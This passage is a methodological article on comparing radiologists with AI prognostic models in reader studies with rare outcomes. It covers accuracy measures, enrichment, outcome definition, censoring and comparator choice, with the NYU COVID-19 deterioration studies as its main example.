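# Comparing radiologists with AI prognostic models when bad outcomes are rare: how to sample patients, score the comparison and read the result

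## Why rare outcomes make reader studies difficult

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of exams, and investigators score their answers against a reference, the best available account of the truth about each patient. In radiology, the readers are usually radiologists and the exams are X-rays, mammograms or scans. Most reader studies use several readers and many patients, so the design is usually called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC). In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every exam. Investigators often use MRMC studies to compare two imaging techniques, or radiologists working with and without software. They can also compare radiologists with an AI model by having both score the same images and checking which answers agree better with what happened to the patients.

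The features of a good reader study are uncontroversial, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. The images come from the clinical population of interest, and the readers resemble the people who would do the job in practice. The readers know neither the patients' disease status nor how common the abnormality is. When the outcome is rare, using images from the clinical population takes far more resources.

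### Detecting a disease and predicting an event

Most reader studies concern detection, where the reader has to decide whether a tumour or fracture was present when the image was taken. A prognostic model estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, makes the same distinction between diagnostic models, which predict whether a condition is present, and prognostic models, which predict whether an outcome will occur. An earlier version of the guideline, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, distinguishes the two by time, with diagnosis concerning the moment of prediction and prognosis concerning an event within a certain period after it.

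So a prognostic question needs a time window. "Will this patient get worse?" has no checkable answer until someone adds "within four days". Once the window is fixed, every patient falls into one of two groups. An event patient had the bad outcome inside the window and a non-event patient did not. The share of event patients in a set is its event rate. (For a condition already present the same share goes by the name prevalence, and many papers use that word for both.)

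The two tasks also differ in how the correct answer is established. In detection, the reference is often other experts' opinion, and experts disagree. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest radiographs for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. For every finding, majority votes agreed with each other better than single readers did, and discussion improved agreement further for some findings. Setting a reference this way takes a lot of work, and a model that was right where the panel was wrong would still be scored as wrong.

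In prognosis, the reference is a later event. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a study at New York University (NYU), counted a patient as deteriorating if they were intubated, admitted to intensive care or died within 96 hours of the chest X-ray. Death does not need a panel to confirm it. Intubation does involve judgement, but it is the judgement of the clinicians treating the patient, not of someone looking at the same image again. Because the investigators work from archived images, they already know each patient's outcome, while the readers do not.

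An X-ray doesn't fully determine what will happen to a patient, so even a flawless reader will predict some outcomes incorrectly. One patient whose X-ray appears in the NYU paper had milder lung findings than two others but deteriorated sooner than either. A middling score on a prognostic task may therefore reflect the limits of the image as much as those of the reader.

### The measures, on ten invented patients

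Suppose a model estimates the risk for each of the ten invented patients below, and a clinic classifies anyone at 40% or above as high risk.

| Patient | Stated risk | High risk (40% or above)? | Event within the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes |
| B | 70% | yes | no |
| C | 60% | yes | yes |
| D | 50% | yes | yes |
| E | 40% | yes | no |
| F | 30% | no | no |
| G | 25% | no | yes |
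| H | 20% | no | no |
| I | 15% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

Four of the ten are event patients, so the event rate is 40%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of event patients whom the model put in the high-risk group. It put A, C and D there but not G, so its sensitivity is 3 of 4, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of non-event patients whom the model left out of that group. It left out F, H, I and J but not B and E, so its specificity is 4 of 6, or 67%.

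*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the high-risk group who had the event, here 3 of 5, or 60%. A doctor who sees a high-risk result wants to know this figure. *Negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of the low-risk group who stayed free of the event, here 4 of 5, or 80%. PPV and NPV are easy to mix up with sensitivity and specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity condition on the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, whereas PPV and NPV condition on the prediction.

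All four numbers are for the 40% threshold. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 25%, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 50%. If it raises the threshold to 60%, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 83%. The sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold make up an operating point. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* connects the operating points for every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 minus specificity on the horizontal. Plotting a whole curve for a radiologist requires ratings of each exam on a fine scale, because yes-or-no answers give only one operating point.

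The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random event patient has a higher score than a random non-event patient, with ties counting half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one event patient and one non-event patient. A outranks all six non-event patients, C and D outrank five each, and G outranks three, so the AUC is 19/24, or 0.79. A perfect ranking would have an AUC of 1.

The *precision-recall curve* plots PPV against sensitivity over all thresholds. (Machine-learning papers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".) The area under it, the *PR AUC*, is approximately the average of the PPVs on reaching each event patient in the ranked list. These are 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C, 3/4 at D and 4/7 at G, which average 0.75. A useless model that gave all ten patients the same risk would have an AUC of 0.5 in any set of patients, but its PR AUC would equal the event rate, here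 0.40, so a PR AUC is hard to interpret without the event rate.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks in the table add up to 4.0 expected events, and four occurred. The five patients with the highest risks average 60%, and three of them had the event. The other five average 20%, and one had the event. The model appears well calibrated on these patients, but ten are too few to show this reliably.

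Dividing every stated risk by ten keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.79 and the PR AUC still 0.75, but the risks now add up to 0.4 expected events when four occurred. A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities, and real models show milder versions of this problem. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was high, at 0.91, but the women had 23% more cancers than the sum of its stated risks.

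### The arithmetic of reading

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept 100 events and 100 non-events as a starting point. However, they call such rules problematic because precision also depends on the model and the setting, and they prefer to calculate the sample size for each study. To illustrate the problem with small samples, they simulated 100 validation studies of a COVID-19 deterioration model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. The model was perfectly calibrated by construction, yet among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the apparent event frequency ranged from about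 60% to 100% between studies.

These rules are for checking a model on its own. A comparison with radiologists must also account for differences between readers, so 100 patients with events, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, may not be enough for a clear answer.

In an unselected set, the number of exams needed is the number of event patients wanted divided by the event rate. Including 100 event patients requires 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 exams at an event rate of 5%, and 10,000 at 1%. In a fully crossed study, each radiologist reads every exam.

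In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists each read 50 chest radiographs without AI help, typically in 3,279 seconds, or about 66 seconds per image. At that pace, one radiologist would need 36 hours, nearly a full working week, to read 2,000 exams, and 182 hours, more than a month of full-time work, to read 10,000. If ten radiologists each read every exam, the total would be ten times as high. Many other exams take longer to read than chest radiographs.

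Large samples are much easier to score with the model. The version that Shamout and colleagues ran in their hospital needed about two seconds per image without specialised graphics hardware, so it could score 2,000 exams unattended in a little over an hour and 10,000 in under six. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* describes consecutive screening cohorts so large that some breast screening institutions cannot afford to store the images and run the software on them. But an investigator who already has the images can usually run the model on all of them, and can almost never ask radiologists to read them all.

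Most of that reading time would also add little precision. For a reader whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, 100 event patients give a 95% margin of error on sensitivity of about 8.5 percentage points either way, however many non-event patients the study adds. Going from 100 non-event patients to 1,900 narrows the margin on specificity from 8.5 points to about 2. The reader therefore interprets 1,800 more exams to improve only the specificity estimate, which was already the easier one to obtain. An unselected set of 200 exams would take less time to read, but at a 5% event rate it would include only about ten event patients, and the margin on sensitivity would widen to about 27 points.

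### Enrichment

Investigators usually address this problem with enrichment, which means sampling so that event patients or difficult exams are more common in the study than in the source cohort. The source cohort is the full group of patients that represents the model's intended use. In the simplest version, investigators take 100 event patients and add only 100 non-event patients. The radiologist then reads 200 exams in under four hours, and the event rate in the study is 50%, compared with 5% in the clinic. Shamout and colleagues used a set of this size, with 100 of its 200 exams drawn from patients who had an adverse event within 96 hours.

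Reader studies commonly use sets enriched with patients who had the outcome. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found a median of about 160 patients' images per study, and on average 49% of the patients had cancer. An unselected set of 160 patients at a 5% event rate would contain eight patients with the event. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, gave 17 readers 500 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. At a cancer rate of 1%, collecting 250 cancers without enrichment would have taken 25,000 mammograms.

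The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the practice with reservations. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises companies on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. The guidance acknowledges that a trial in real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare, and describes an enriched study of archived exams as "a possible surrogate". It covers detection aids, not prognostic models, but its reasoning about rare conditions and its two concerns about enriched studies apply to both.

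The FDA warns that enriching a study with patients who have the condition biases PPV and NPV, since both depend on how common the condition is. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, investigators matched 129 malignant lesions with 129 benign ones to get more precise estimates, accepting that their PPV, NPV and PR AUC would not transfer directly to a clinic. Enrichment may leave some measures unchanged but will alter others, so whether the radiologists or the model appear to do better could depend on which measure the investigators chose.

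The other question is whether enrichment changes how radiologists read. Radiologists who see a patient with the event in every second exam, or who know that they will, may start to call more exams positive. The FDA calls the resulting distortion context bias and notes that it can also affect sensitivity, specificity and AUC. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested for this effect by having radiologists read the same 100 mammograms once hidden in ordinary screening work, where about 1% of exams showed cancer, and once in a laboratory set where half did. A trained model with fixed settings computes each score from that exam alone, so the other exams in the set don't affect it. If they do affect radiologists, enrichment changes only the radiologists' side of the comparison.

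## Fixing the question: outcome, time window, inputs and comparator

Before drawing a sample, investigators have to decide what the radiologists and the model will predict, for which patients, over what period and from what information. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, recommends writing these choices down under the acronym PICOTS: population, index model (the one under test), comparator, outcome, timing, and setting with intended use. These choices can change the result of the comparison. In the NYU study, changing the timing alone turns the model's lead into a tie.

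Shamout and colleagues wanted a tool for emergency department staff that would estimate how likely a patient with COVID-19 is to get worse in the few days after a chest X-ray. They started with 19,957 X-ray exams, taken between 3 March and 13 May 2020, from 4,722 patients who had tested positive. After exclusions, they put 2,943 patients in a training set and 718 in a test set. The test set contains 770 exams, all from the emergency department because the tool would be used there. The cases in the reader study were drawn from this test set.

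### The outcome

The NYU outcome is a composite of intubation, admission to intensive care and death in hospital. If a patient had more than one of these events, only the time of the first mattered.

There are decent reasons to combine outcomes. Death is often a very late sign of deterioration, according to *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, a plan for defining the deteriorated ward patient. Transfer to intensive care comes earlier, but *Machine learning-based model for prediction of clinical deterioration in hospitalized patients* argues that using transfer alone misses some severe COVID-19 cases, and favours a composite of transfer, death and the need for intensive breathing support. A composite also yields more events, which helps when events are rare. Composites have remained in use since the pandemic. *Multicenter Development and Prospective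 Validation of eCARTv5*, a study of an early-warning score for hospital wards, uses death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as its outcome.

*Competing-risk analysis of coronavirus disease 2019 in-hospital mortality* objects that a composite outcome treats intensive care and death as equal when they aren't. A model could get a high combined AUC by predicting transfers to intensive care well, even if it predicted deaths poorly.

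Two of the components, admission to intensive care and intubation, are also a problem because clinicians decide whether they happen. Of the 369 adverse events in the NYU test set, 113 were admissions to intensive care and 97 were intubations, which together make up 57%. The other 159 were deaths. Clinicians' decisions depend on how sick the patient is, but also on the patient's advance directives, the doctor's opinion, local protocols and whether a bed is free.

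Belgian hospital data show that admission to intensive care can be a poor measure of how ill a patient is. In *Predicting COVID-19 progression in hospitalized patients in Belgium from a multi-state model*, patients aged 80 or over were much less likely than younger patients to go to intensive care (a ratio of 0.43) and much more likely to die in hospital (4.50). Retirement home residents were also less likely to go to intensive care (0.63) and more likely to die in hospital (1.86). Transfers to intensive care were less likely when the units were overloaded (0.79) and more likely in university hospitals (1.88).

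Adding death to the composite partly fixes this, because a frail patient who stays on the ward and dies within the window still counts as having an event. The composite still misses a ward patient who dies on day six, after the window closes. The mix of events can also change while the outcome definition stays the same. When the NYU team later ran an early version of the model silently on new patients, admissions to intensive care made up 66% of events and deaths 18%, compared with 31% and 43% in the test set.

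### Treatment between the X-ray and the outcome

Treatment given after the X-ray also affects which patients go on to have the event. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model's developers ignored treatment, its predicted risks hold only "under current care". Their example is a model that predicted death from pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have deprived them of that treatment.

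In a reader study, treatment can make a sound judgement look like an error. Suppose a radiologist sees extensive pneumonia and rates a patient as high risk. The ward team also notices it and treats the patient early, and the patient recovers without intensive care. The high rating then lowers the radiologist's score. A model trained on the same hospital's outcomes could have learned which patients with alarming images tend to recover there.

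van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, propose that developers state exactly which risk they are predicting when treatment may start after the prediction. For a COVID-19 patient, one could ask for the chance of death under the hospital's usual care, the chance of death or intensive treatment, or the chance of death if the patient got no intensive treatment at all. The NYU composite corresponds to the chance of death or intensive treatment. A radiologist who hears only "probability of deterioration" might have any of them in mind, so the instructions to readers should spell out the events that count.

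### When the X-ray influences the outcome

The X-ray can also affect the outcome directly. The NYU team dropped the 783 exams that had no radiology report, so the treating doctors could use a report for every exam that remained. If a report of extensive lung damage helped persuade them to move a patient to intensive care, the outcome partly reflects how someone first read the image. One question in PROBAST+AI is whether the outcome was established without knowledge of the predictors. The answer is mostly yes for deaths, but probably no for intubation and intensive care.

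The extreme version of this problem is incorporation bias, in which the inputs to a prediction also help define the outcome. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a sepsis algorithm that reportedly used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. It did well on old records and worse on new patients, because doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection. The NYU case is milder, since the X-ray is not part of the definition of deterioration. Still, radiologists or a model will score better on the composite outcome if they react to an image as the treating team did. It is unclear which of them this helps more, because the two radiologists worked at the hospital and presumably shared its habits, while the model was trained on thousands of exams labelled with the hospital's decisions.

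Sepsis researchers rescore the model using only predictions made before clinicians acted, a check that would also work here. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, this lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.03 in four health systems. The size of the effect depends on how the outcome is defined and which action counts as the clinicians' first response. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cutting off predictions at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC under two definitions of sepsis and changed it slightly under a third. Under one of the two unaffected definitions, cutting off at the first lactate test instead lowered the AUC to 0.75.

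The equivalent for chest X-rays would be to repeat the comparison without patients whom staff intubated or moved to intensive care within an hour or two of the X-ray. One patient pictured in the NYU paper went to intensive care 30 minutes after the X-ray, and staff could quite possibly have made that decision without the image. A second analysis with death as the only outcome would also be useful, although it would be less precise because there would be fewer events.

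### The time window

Shamout and colleagues used four time windows, all starting at the time of the X-ray. In the test set, 74 exams (9.6%) were followed by an event within 24 hours, 101 (13.1%) within 48 hours, 130 (16.9%) within 72 hours and 156 (20.3%) within 96 hours. An event within 24 hours also counts in the three longer windows, so the four results are not independent evidence.

The right time window depends on the decision the prediction will inform. A manager deciding how many intensive care beds to keep free tonight needs the 24-hour risk, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient or send them home needs the risk over a longer period. A short window has fewer events, and some will be in patients whose condition is already obvious at the bedside. Lengthening the window adds events but also leaves more time for treatment and complications that nobody could have predicted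 from an image.

Any cut-off puts some very similar patients in different groups. Another patient pictured in the paper went to intensive care after 95 hours, and would have been a non-event patient if the transfer had happened after 96. More seriously, 82 of the 156 exams with an event within 96 hours had it after the first 24, so they count as non-event exams in the 24-hour analysis. A reader who rates one of these patients as high-risk has correctly foreseen an event, but the rating counts against the reader in that analysis.

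This may have hurt the radiologists more than the model. The model produced a separate probability for each time window, but the radiologists had to "assign the overall probability of deterioration to each scan across all time windows". That seems to mean one rating for all four windows, though the wording isn't conclusive. If so, they could not indicate that a patient was likely to get worse, but not that day.

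Investigators should therefore choose one main time window before anyone reads an image, tell the readers what it is and collect a rating for it. Otherwise they can look at four results and emphasise the one they prefer.

### Patients whose outcome is incomplete

A time window is useful only if we know what happened to each patient until it closed. When the NYU data ended on 13 May 2020, many patients were still in hospital, and the team excluded all 5,213 of their exams, about a quarter of the starting set. This is understandable, because nobody knew yet how those stays would end, but it selects patients by something that happens after the X-ray. An emergency doctor cannot apply the same rule, because they cannot tell who will still be in hospital on a given date weeks later.

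Selection of this kind can distort results badly. Patients with mild illness go home soon and some of the sickest die soon, so those still in hospital on a given day tend to be recent arrivals and patients whose illness falls between those extremes. *Lessons learned* (Lucke, Hazard and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in an Israeli registry of 2,675 COVID-19 patients, of whom 311 were still in hospital when the data ended. Excluding these 311 removed a tenth of the patients admitted in a moderate or severe state but a third of those admitted in a critical state. Among critical patients aged 60 to 80, the estimated probability of death within 30 days was 0.63 with the exclusion and 0.34 with everyone included.

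The NYU exclusion was also broader than the question required. A patient who had an X-ray on 20 April and was still on the ward on 13 May has a complete 96-hour record. Only exams from about 9 May onwards were too recent to have one. The team would have removed some of the 5,213 exams anyway, because it also excluded 6,260 exams taken after an adverse event and 187 of patients already on a ventilator. The rest probably included patients who went to intensive care and were alive there weeks later, and patients who stayed on the ward without an event. Removing both groups leaves a higher proportion of quick recoveries and deaths, which may be easier to tell apart. If so, the exclusion raised the scores of both the radiologists and the model, but the published numbers are not enough to check this.

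A cleaner rule is to exclude by calendar date. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* limited its outcome analyses to patients admitted at least two weeks before data extraction, whether or not they had left hospital. For a 96-hour window, the last eligible exam would be taken 96 hours before extraction.

Follow-up will still end early for some patients, and the reason matters. *Censoring* means that observation stops before the window closes, so the outcome is unknown. A *competing event* prevents the outcome from happening. Discharge competes with in-hospital death because someone who goes home alive can no longer die in hospital.

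Treating discharge as censoring rather than as a competing event inflates the estimated risk of dying in hospital. If 60 of 100 patients go home well on day two and 10 of the other 40 die on day three, the risk is 10%. A standard survival analysis that censors the 60 gives 10 in 40, or 25%, because it treats them as if they would have died at the same rate as those who stayed. Lucke and colleagues found an error of this type in the Israeli data, where the estimated 30-day risk of death was 0.37 when the analysis ignored discharge as a competing event and 0.24 when it accounted for it.

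Transfers to another facility need to be handled differently from discharges home. In *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness*, an analysis of 478 patients in Barcelona, one version counted discharge home as a competing event and censored patients transferred to another facility. Censoring transfers seems right, because a patient who moves to another hospital may well deteriorate there. According to *Informative Censoring*, New York City hospitals in spring 2020 often sent dying patients to outside hospices and long-term care, and did not always hear about their deaths. A study that counts only deaths in hospital would label some of those patients as non-event patients.

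In a reader study, each sampled patient needs a definite label. A patient who went home can count as a non-event, ideally after a check for readmission or death within the time window. A patient who transferred to another hospital has no label until someone obtains that hospital's records. If some outcomes stay unknown, the analysis can give extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes, which is better than counting the patients with unknown outcomes as non-events.

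The composite outcome helps a little here because it includes death. If the outcome were intensive care alone, death on the ward would be a competing event. With the composite, the main competing event left is discharge.

### What each side gets to see

The NYU team built two models. The image model, COVID-GMIC, is a neural network that takes a single chest X-ray as input. The clinical-variables model, COVID-GBM, uses only age, weight, body mass index, seven vital signs such as oxygen saturation, and 24 laboratory measurements. The team also combined the two models by taking a weighted average of their predictions.

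In the reader study, the radiologists and COVID-GMIC both worked from the X-ray without clinical variables, so this is the comparison the design supports. Neither can be compared fairly with COVID-GBM, which used blood tests and vital signs. Shamout and colleagues acknowledge this for the radiologists and list COVID-GBM only for reference.

Giving the radiologist and the model the same inputs can make the comparison unrealistic. A radiologist usually knows the patient's age and the reason for the exam, and can open earlier images. Withholding all this tests what a reader can get from one X-ray, but it does not measure what radiologists do in the clinic. To find out whether a hospital would gain from the software, a study should give each side whatever it would have in use, including the clinical record for the radiologist if the model has it. Either design is defensible if the conclusion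 is limited to what was tested.

### What the NYU reader study found

The reader sample had 200 frontal chest X-rays, one per patient. The team drew 100 at random from test-set patients who had an adverse event within 96 hours and the other 100 from the rest of the test set. Two chest radiologists from the hospital read them, A with 3 years of experience and B with 17. The table gives each AUC with its 95% confidence interval.

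| Source of the prediction | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 0.613 (0.519–0.705) | 0.645 (0.571–0.731) | 0.691 (0.618–0.770) | 0.740 (0.674–0.814) |
| Radiologist B | 0.637 (0.547–0.730) | 0.636 (0.552–0.716) | 0.658 (0.588–0.738) | 0.713 (0.649–0.786) |
| A and B averaged | 0.642 (0.555–0.729) | 0.663 (0.589–0.746) | 0.692 (0.621–0.766) | 0.741 (0.678–0.809) |
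| Image model | 0.642 (0.554–0.734) | 0.701 (0.627–0.781) | 0.751 (0.685–0.821) | 0.808 (0.750–0.870) |
| Clinical-variables model | 0.704 (0.632–0.784) | 0.719 (0.648–0.794) | 0.750 (0.684–0.821) | 0.787 (0.727–0.850) |
| Both models combined | 0.708 (0.637–0.799) | 0.702 (0.633–0.775) | 0.778 (0.719–0.851) | 0.819 (0.763–0.885) |

The 0.741 that the paper calls the average AUC of the two radiologists must be the AUC of their averaged ratings. Their individual AUCs were 0.740 and 0.713, which have a mean of 0.727. Averaging two ratings cancels some of the noise in each, so it often ranks patients better than either rating alone.

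At 24 hours, the image model and the averaged radiologists both had a ROC AUC of 0.642. At 96 hours, the model was ahead by 0.067. The model's PR AUC was slightly lower than the radiologists' at 24 hours (0.381 against 0.403) and higher at 96 hours (0.789 against 0.740). Shamout and colleagues describe the model as comparable to the radiologists overall and better from 48 hours on. "Comparable" is the safer description because there were only two readers and the confidence intervals for the model and the radiologists overlap in every time window.

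The image model's 96-hour AUC was 0.808 on the reader sample but 0.738 on the full test set, so the higher figure depends partly on how the team picked the sample's 200 exams.

### The second study

An overlapping group then reported a new reader study in *COVID-19 Prognosis via Self-Supervised Representation Learning and Multi-Image Prediction* (Sriram, Muckley and colleagues, 2021). They gave two chest radiologists from the same hospital 200 sequences of X-rays instead of 200 single images. The team reasoned that radiologists judge a patient's likely course from changes between images, and radiologists had told them that this was difficult with single images. The new model took up to 15 days of X-rays and the times between them. On the test set, adding the earlier images raised its 96-hour AUC from 0.768 to 0.786.

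The second study also scored each type of event separately.

| Event and window | Model | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event, 24 hours | 0.785 (0.717–0.852) | 0.786 (0.694–0.840) | 0.789 (0.709–0.846) |
| Any event, 96 hours | 0.790 (0.727–0.853) | 0.739 (0.658–0.797) | 0.751 (0.684–0.816) |
| Intensive care, 24 hours | 0.773 (0.690–0.856) | 0.733 (0.648–0.821) | 0.751 (0.650–0.827) |
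| Intensive care, 96 hours | 0.747 (0.668–0.823) | 0.676 (0.604–0.764) | 0.692 (0.613–0.768) |
| Intubation, 24 hours | 0.768 (0.661–0.874) | 0.828 (0.747–0.883) | 0.844 (0.755–0.887) |
| Intubation, 96 hours | 0.690 (0.595–0.784) | 0.704 (0.614–0.776) | 0.704 (0.609–0.771) |
| Death, 24 hours | 0.785 (0.683–0.888) | 0.673 (0.530–0.811) | 0.590 (0.429–0.722) |
| Death, 96 hours | 0.814 (0.750–0.879) | 0.643 (0.547–0.729) | 0.631 (0.546–0.728) |

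For any event, the radiologists and the model again tied at 24 hours, and the model led at 96. (Averaging the radiologists' ratings gave 0.784 and 0.754. The intervals printed for these averages must contain a mistake, since the one for 0.784 runs from 0.703 to 0.774.) But the radiologists were better than the model at predicting intubation within 24 hours, and much worse at predicting death in either window. This shows the weakness of composite outcomes, since the result for "any event" depends on how many of the events are deaths.

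Part of the radiologists' success in predicting intubation may have come from spotting a treatment that had already started. They noticed breathing tubes and other support devices in some images that should have been taken before any adverse event. The team audited the data and found that some of these patients had no intubation in their electronic records, and that for others the recorded time was too late. The team let the radiologists predict an event whenever they saw a device, reasoning that the model could use the same clue. The first study drew on the same hospital's records and may have had the same problem, though its authors don't mention it.

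The gap in predicting deaths is harder to explain. One untested possibility is that a network trained on outcomes picks up signs of age and frailty in an X-ray, while radiologists concentrate on the state of the lungs. In the Belgian data, age and frailty raised the risk of death but lowered the chance of intensive care.

Both studies compared networks built in 2020 with two radiologists at a time, on a disease that had been unknown a year earlier. They are too old to show how current models compare with radiologists, but they remain useful because the papers include enough detail to show where the design choices affect the answer.

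### Was it a fair contest?

COVID-GMIC was trained on 5,224 exams labelled with the outcome it would later predict, in patients from the same hospital and the same two months. Radiologists learn to find and describe disease, and Sriram and colleagues acknowledge that rating the probability of a future event may not be part of their standard work. They suggest that practice could improve the results. Neither paper mentions a practice round in which the radiologists learned what had happened to earlier patients.

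One can still argue that the comparison is fair, because a hospital would face the same imbalance. It would install a trained model and employ radiologists as they are, so comparing them that way is realistic. Both sides also had the same images. The radiologists' unfamiliarity with percentages is less of a problem because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

However, feedback can improve how well radiologists rank patients by risk. Shamout and colleagues suspect that the model won because clinicians did not yet know which patterns in the lungs predict deterioration rather than show current severity. If so, the model's advantage came partly from having seen the outcomes of thousands of exams, which the radiologists had not. The model also averaged the scores that nine trained networks gave to ten slightly altered copies of each image, whereas each radiologist gave a single opinion.

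The study seems a fair test of whether this model could rank patients from one X-ray at least as well as radiologists who had never practised the task, which is a fairly narrow question. It doesn't show that the image contains something that radiologists cannot learn to see. The team could have tested this quickly by letting radiologists practise on some of its thousands of training exams with known outcomes. At the reading speed used earlier, a radiologist could have gone through 200 of them in under four hours. If this practice had closed the gap, the obvious remedy would have been to train radiologists, with or without software.

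### Choosing the comparator

Both NYU studies compared a model with unaided radiologists. That comparison fits a plan to use the software alone, or when no radiologist is available to read the image quickly. But Shamout and colleagues describe their system as a way to assist frontline doctors. For that use, the relevant comparison is between readers with the software and the same readers without it.

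The two designs can give different answers. A model with a lower AUC than the radiologists may still help them if it catches patients they miss, while one with a higher AUC may add nothing if they ignore it, or do harm if they follow it when it is wrong. The NYU results can't be used to estimate even roughly whether a model would help radiologists, because they include an average of the two radiologists and a combination of the two models, but no combination of a radiologist with a model.

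Enrichment should also cause less distortion in aided designs. If a high event rate makes readers more suspicious, it does so with and without the software, so at least some of the effect should cancel rather than affect only one side of the comparison.

Radiologists may not be the right people to compare with. In an emergency department, the doctor at the bedside decides whom to admit, using the X-ray report along with everything else. A simpler model is another possible comparator. Shamout and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical formula, on the clinical variables, and it reached an AUC of 0.728 for the 96-hour outcome, compared with 0.738 for COVID-GMIC on the full test set. The difference of 0.01 means little because the two figures come from slightly different sets of data on the same group of patients. A hospital that already records vital signs and blood tests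 would want to know what the image model adds to a formula like that, and outperforming two radiologists does not show this.

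## Drawing the sample: the main schemes and what each costs

Once investigators have fixed the outcome and the time window, they can tell which patients in the source cohort had the event. They usually have more exams than radiologists can read, so they must choose a sample. In *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, Holtman, Berger and colleagues compare designs for conditions that affect at most a tenth of the tested patients. They left out prognostic tests, but most of the designs also apply to them. Archived X-rays make some of the designs easier to use, because a radiologist can read an image years after it was taken.

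### Consecutive patients

The simplest scheme is to take every eligible patient from a start date onwards until there are enough. Nobody picks individual patients, so the sample has the clinic's event rate and its usual mix of easy and difficult exams. The FDA considers this an acceptable way to collect exams. A simple random sample of the whole source cohort works equally well and avoids filling the study with patients from a single month, which matters when a disease or its treatment is changing quickly.

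The drawback is the large number of exams needed, as calculated earlier. In an example from Holtman and colleagues, a consecutive sample of 6,146 children with chronic gut symptoms would include only 61 with inflammatory bowel disease. Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, describe a trial of digital against film mammography that enrolled 49,528 women to detect an AUC difference of 0.06. They consider such a study too expensive for a single manufacturer.

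### Outcome-stratified sampling

Here the investigators split the source cohort into event and non-event patients and draw a chosen number at random from each group. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* took all 129 eligible exams with a malignant lesion from 2015 to 2020, a sampling fraction of 100%, and drew 129 benign exams at random from the eligible pool. The two groups kept their natural differences, including in median lesion size, which was 2.0 cm for malignant lesions and 0.9 cm for benign ones.

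The main advantage is that each group still represents its counterpart in the clinic. Only the proportions are wrong, and the investigators can correct them with weights because they know both sampling fractions. The main disadvantage is the artificial event rate, which changes some scores and may change how radiologists read.

The scheme also requires outcomes for the whole cohort, so it can't be used when readers have to interpret each exam before the outcome occurs. Investigators can then oversample patients at higher risk. Holtman and colleagues give the example of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease more common in older people, for which a study could recruit a larger share of its older patients. This produces more patients who have the outcome without requiring investigators to know outcomes in advance, but it relies on a good guess about who is at risk.

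The event and non-event patients must come from the same source cohort. If the event patients come from an intensive care unit and the others from an outpatient clinic, telling the groups apart is much too easy, and a model might do well by recognising the type of X-ray machine. Holtman and colleagues call this a two-gate design and cite evidence that it inflates the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, about fivefold on average. Such a study also has no meaningful sampling fractions, so weighting cannot correct the bias.

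### How much precision enrichment buys

The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation from 1982, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUC. It needs the AUC itself, A, the number of event patients, n₁, and the number of non-event patients, n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random event patients both score above one random non-event patient. Q₂ is the chance that one random event patient scores above two random non-event patients. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

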